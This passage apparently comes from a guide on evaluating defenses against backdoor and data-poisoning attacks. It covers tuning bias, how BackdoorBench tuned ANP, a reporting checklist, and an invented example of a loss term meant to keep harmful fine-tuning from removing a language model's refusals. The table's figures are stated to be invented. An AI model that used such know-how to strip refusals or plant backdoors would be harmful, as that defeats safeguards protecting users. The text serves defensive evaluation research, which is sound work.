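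Picking the best of many settings also favors lucky results. Suppose 20 versions of a defense all have a true attack success rate of 20%, and the evaluator tests each in 30 trials. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will average below 8%. The evaluator should therefore run the chosen version again with new seeds and report only the new runs.

An attacker can improve the poisons by measuring attack success in practice runs, but a defender can't choose settings that way, because the defender doesn't know the trigger or the answer the attacker wants.

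BackdoorBench gives one of its defenses, ANP, an advantage by using attack success on the test set to choose its threshold. ANP disables neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, and the threshold controls how many. Xu and colleagues instead chose the threshold with a rule that never uses attack success, and applied ANP to models that had never been properly poisoned. The loss of accuracy rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points in the BadNets experiments and from 1.8 to 6.8 in the WaNet experiments. Xu and colleagues had predicted that the two rules would agree within a point.

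Stopping training at the epoch with the lowest attack success would be the same mistake. A defender can instead choose settings by clean accuracy on trusted data, or plant triggers in a practice dataset and tune the defense against those. The evaluator then has to test the tuned defense against attacks that were not used for tuning.

### A reporting list

A reviewer should be able to find the following in a paper:

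- who trains the model, and what every party can change and know
- the full settings of the original attack setup, the defended pipeline and the undefended counterpart, including how the evaluator chose them
- the attack success rate in both baselines, with the number of training runs and the result of each
- every adaptive attack tried, including the failures, with what the attacker knew and how much tuning it got
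- clean accuracy with and without the defense, on poisoned data and on data with no poison
- the computing time with and without the defense on the same hardware, and the time spent on tuning.

The reported settings should include the number of poisoned examples as well as the percentage, because a percentage alone can mislead. In Armory's *Poisoning*, a 2022 guide to software for testing attacks and defenses, the fraction of poisoned data refers to a single class for one backdoor attack but to the whole dataset for Witches' Brew. On CIFAR-10, "5%" would mean 250 images in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

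Average accuracy can hide damage to one class. If a defense lowers accuracy on one of ten equally large classes by 40 points and doesn't change the others, the average falls by only 4 points. Armory therefore reports accuracy on the attacked class separately. It can also compare defenses that filter the data with a perfect filter, which removes every poisoned example and nothing else. No real defender could use such a filter, but the comparison shows how much of the remaining damage a better filter could prevent.

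A defense's running time may determine whether a company can use it. Several of the defenses that Abad and colleagues tried did not finish within ten hours. Some also took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, so timing a defense only on backdoored models may underestimate how long it takes in everyday use.

### One result, three claims

Suppose a developer has designed a loss term to stop harmful fine-tuning data from removing a language model's refusals. The developer can use it in a hosted fine-tuning service, offer it to other companies as a drop-in component, or train a model with it and publish the weights. The table gives invented results for all three uses. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model answers after fine-tuning, averaged over ten training runs.

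| Where the fine-tuning happens | Harmful data | Attack success without the loss term | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack setup | existing | 85% | 50% |
| Developer's service | existing | 60% | 4% |
| Developer's service | prepared for this pipeline | 70% | 15% |
| Company A's pipeline | existing | 75% | 45% |
| Company B's pipeline | existing | 65% | 25% |
| A downloader's computer | chosen by the downloader | 88% | 84% |

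In the last row, the developer used the loss term before publishing the weights, and the downloader fine-tuned without it. The evaluator searched 40 combinations of fine-tuning settings for each model, then reran the most harmful combination with new seeds.

For the hosted service, the developer could write: "In our pipeline, the strongest attack we found made the model answer 15% of harmful requests on average, and 24% in the worst of ten runs. Without the loss term, the average was 70%." The two rows for the developer's service support this claim. The 4% belongs in the paper too, but not as the headline result, because it applies only to attackers who know nothing about the service.

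For a drop-in component, the claim would be: "Added to three pipelines it was not designed for, the loss term lowered attack success by 30 to 40 percentage points, but the models still answered 25% to 50% of harmful requests." The three pipelines are the original attack setup and the two companies' pipelines. The developer's own service is excluded because its other settings may have been chosen to suit the loss term. Nobody designed the harmful data in these three pipelines to get past the defense, so an attacker who knows about the defense might succeed more often.

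For published weights, the developer could only write: "After the most effective fine-tuning we found, the model answered 84% of harmful requests, compared with 88% for a model trained without the loss term." This doesn't claim protection, and if results vary by about 5 points from run to run, even the 4-point difference could be chance. The 15% from the hosted service doesn't apply to published weights.
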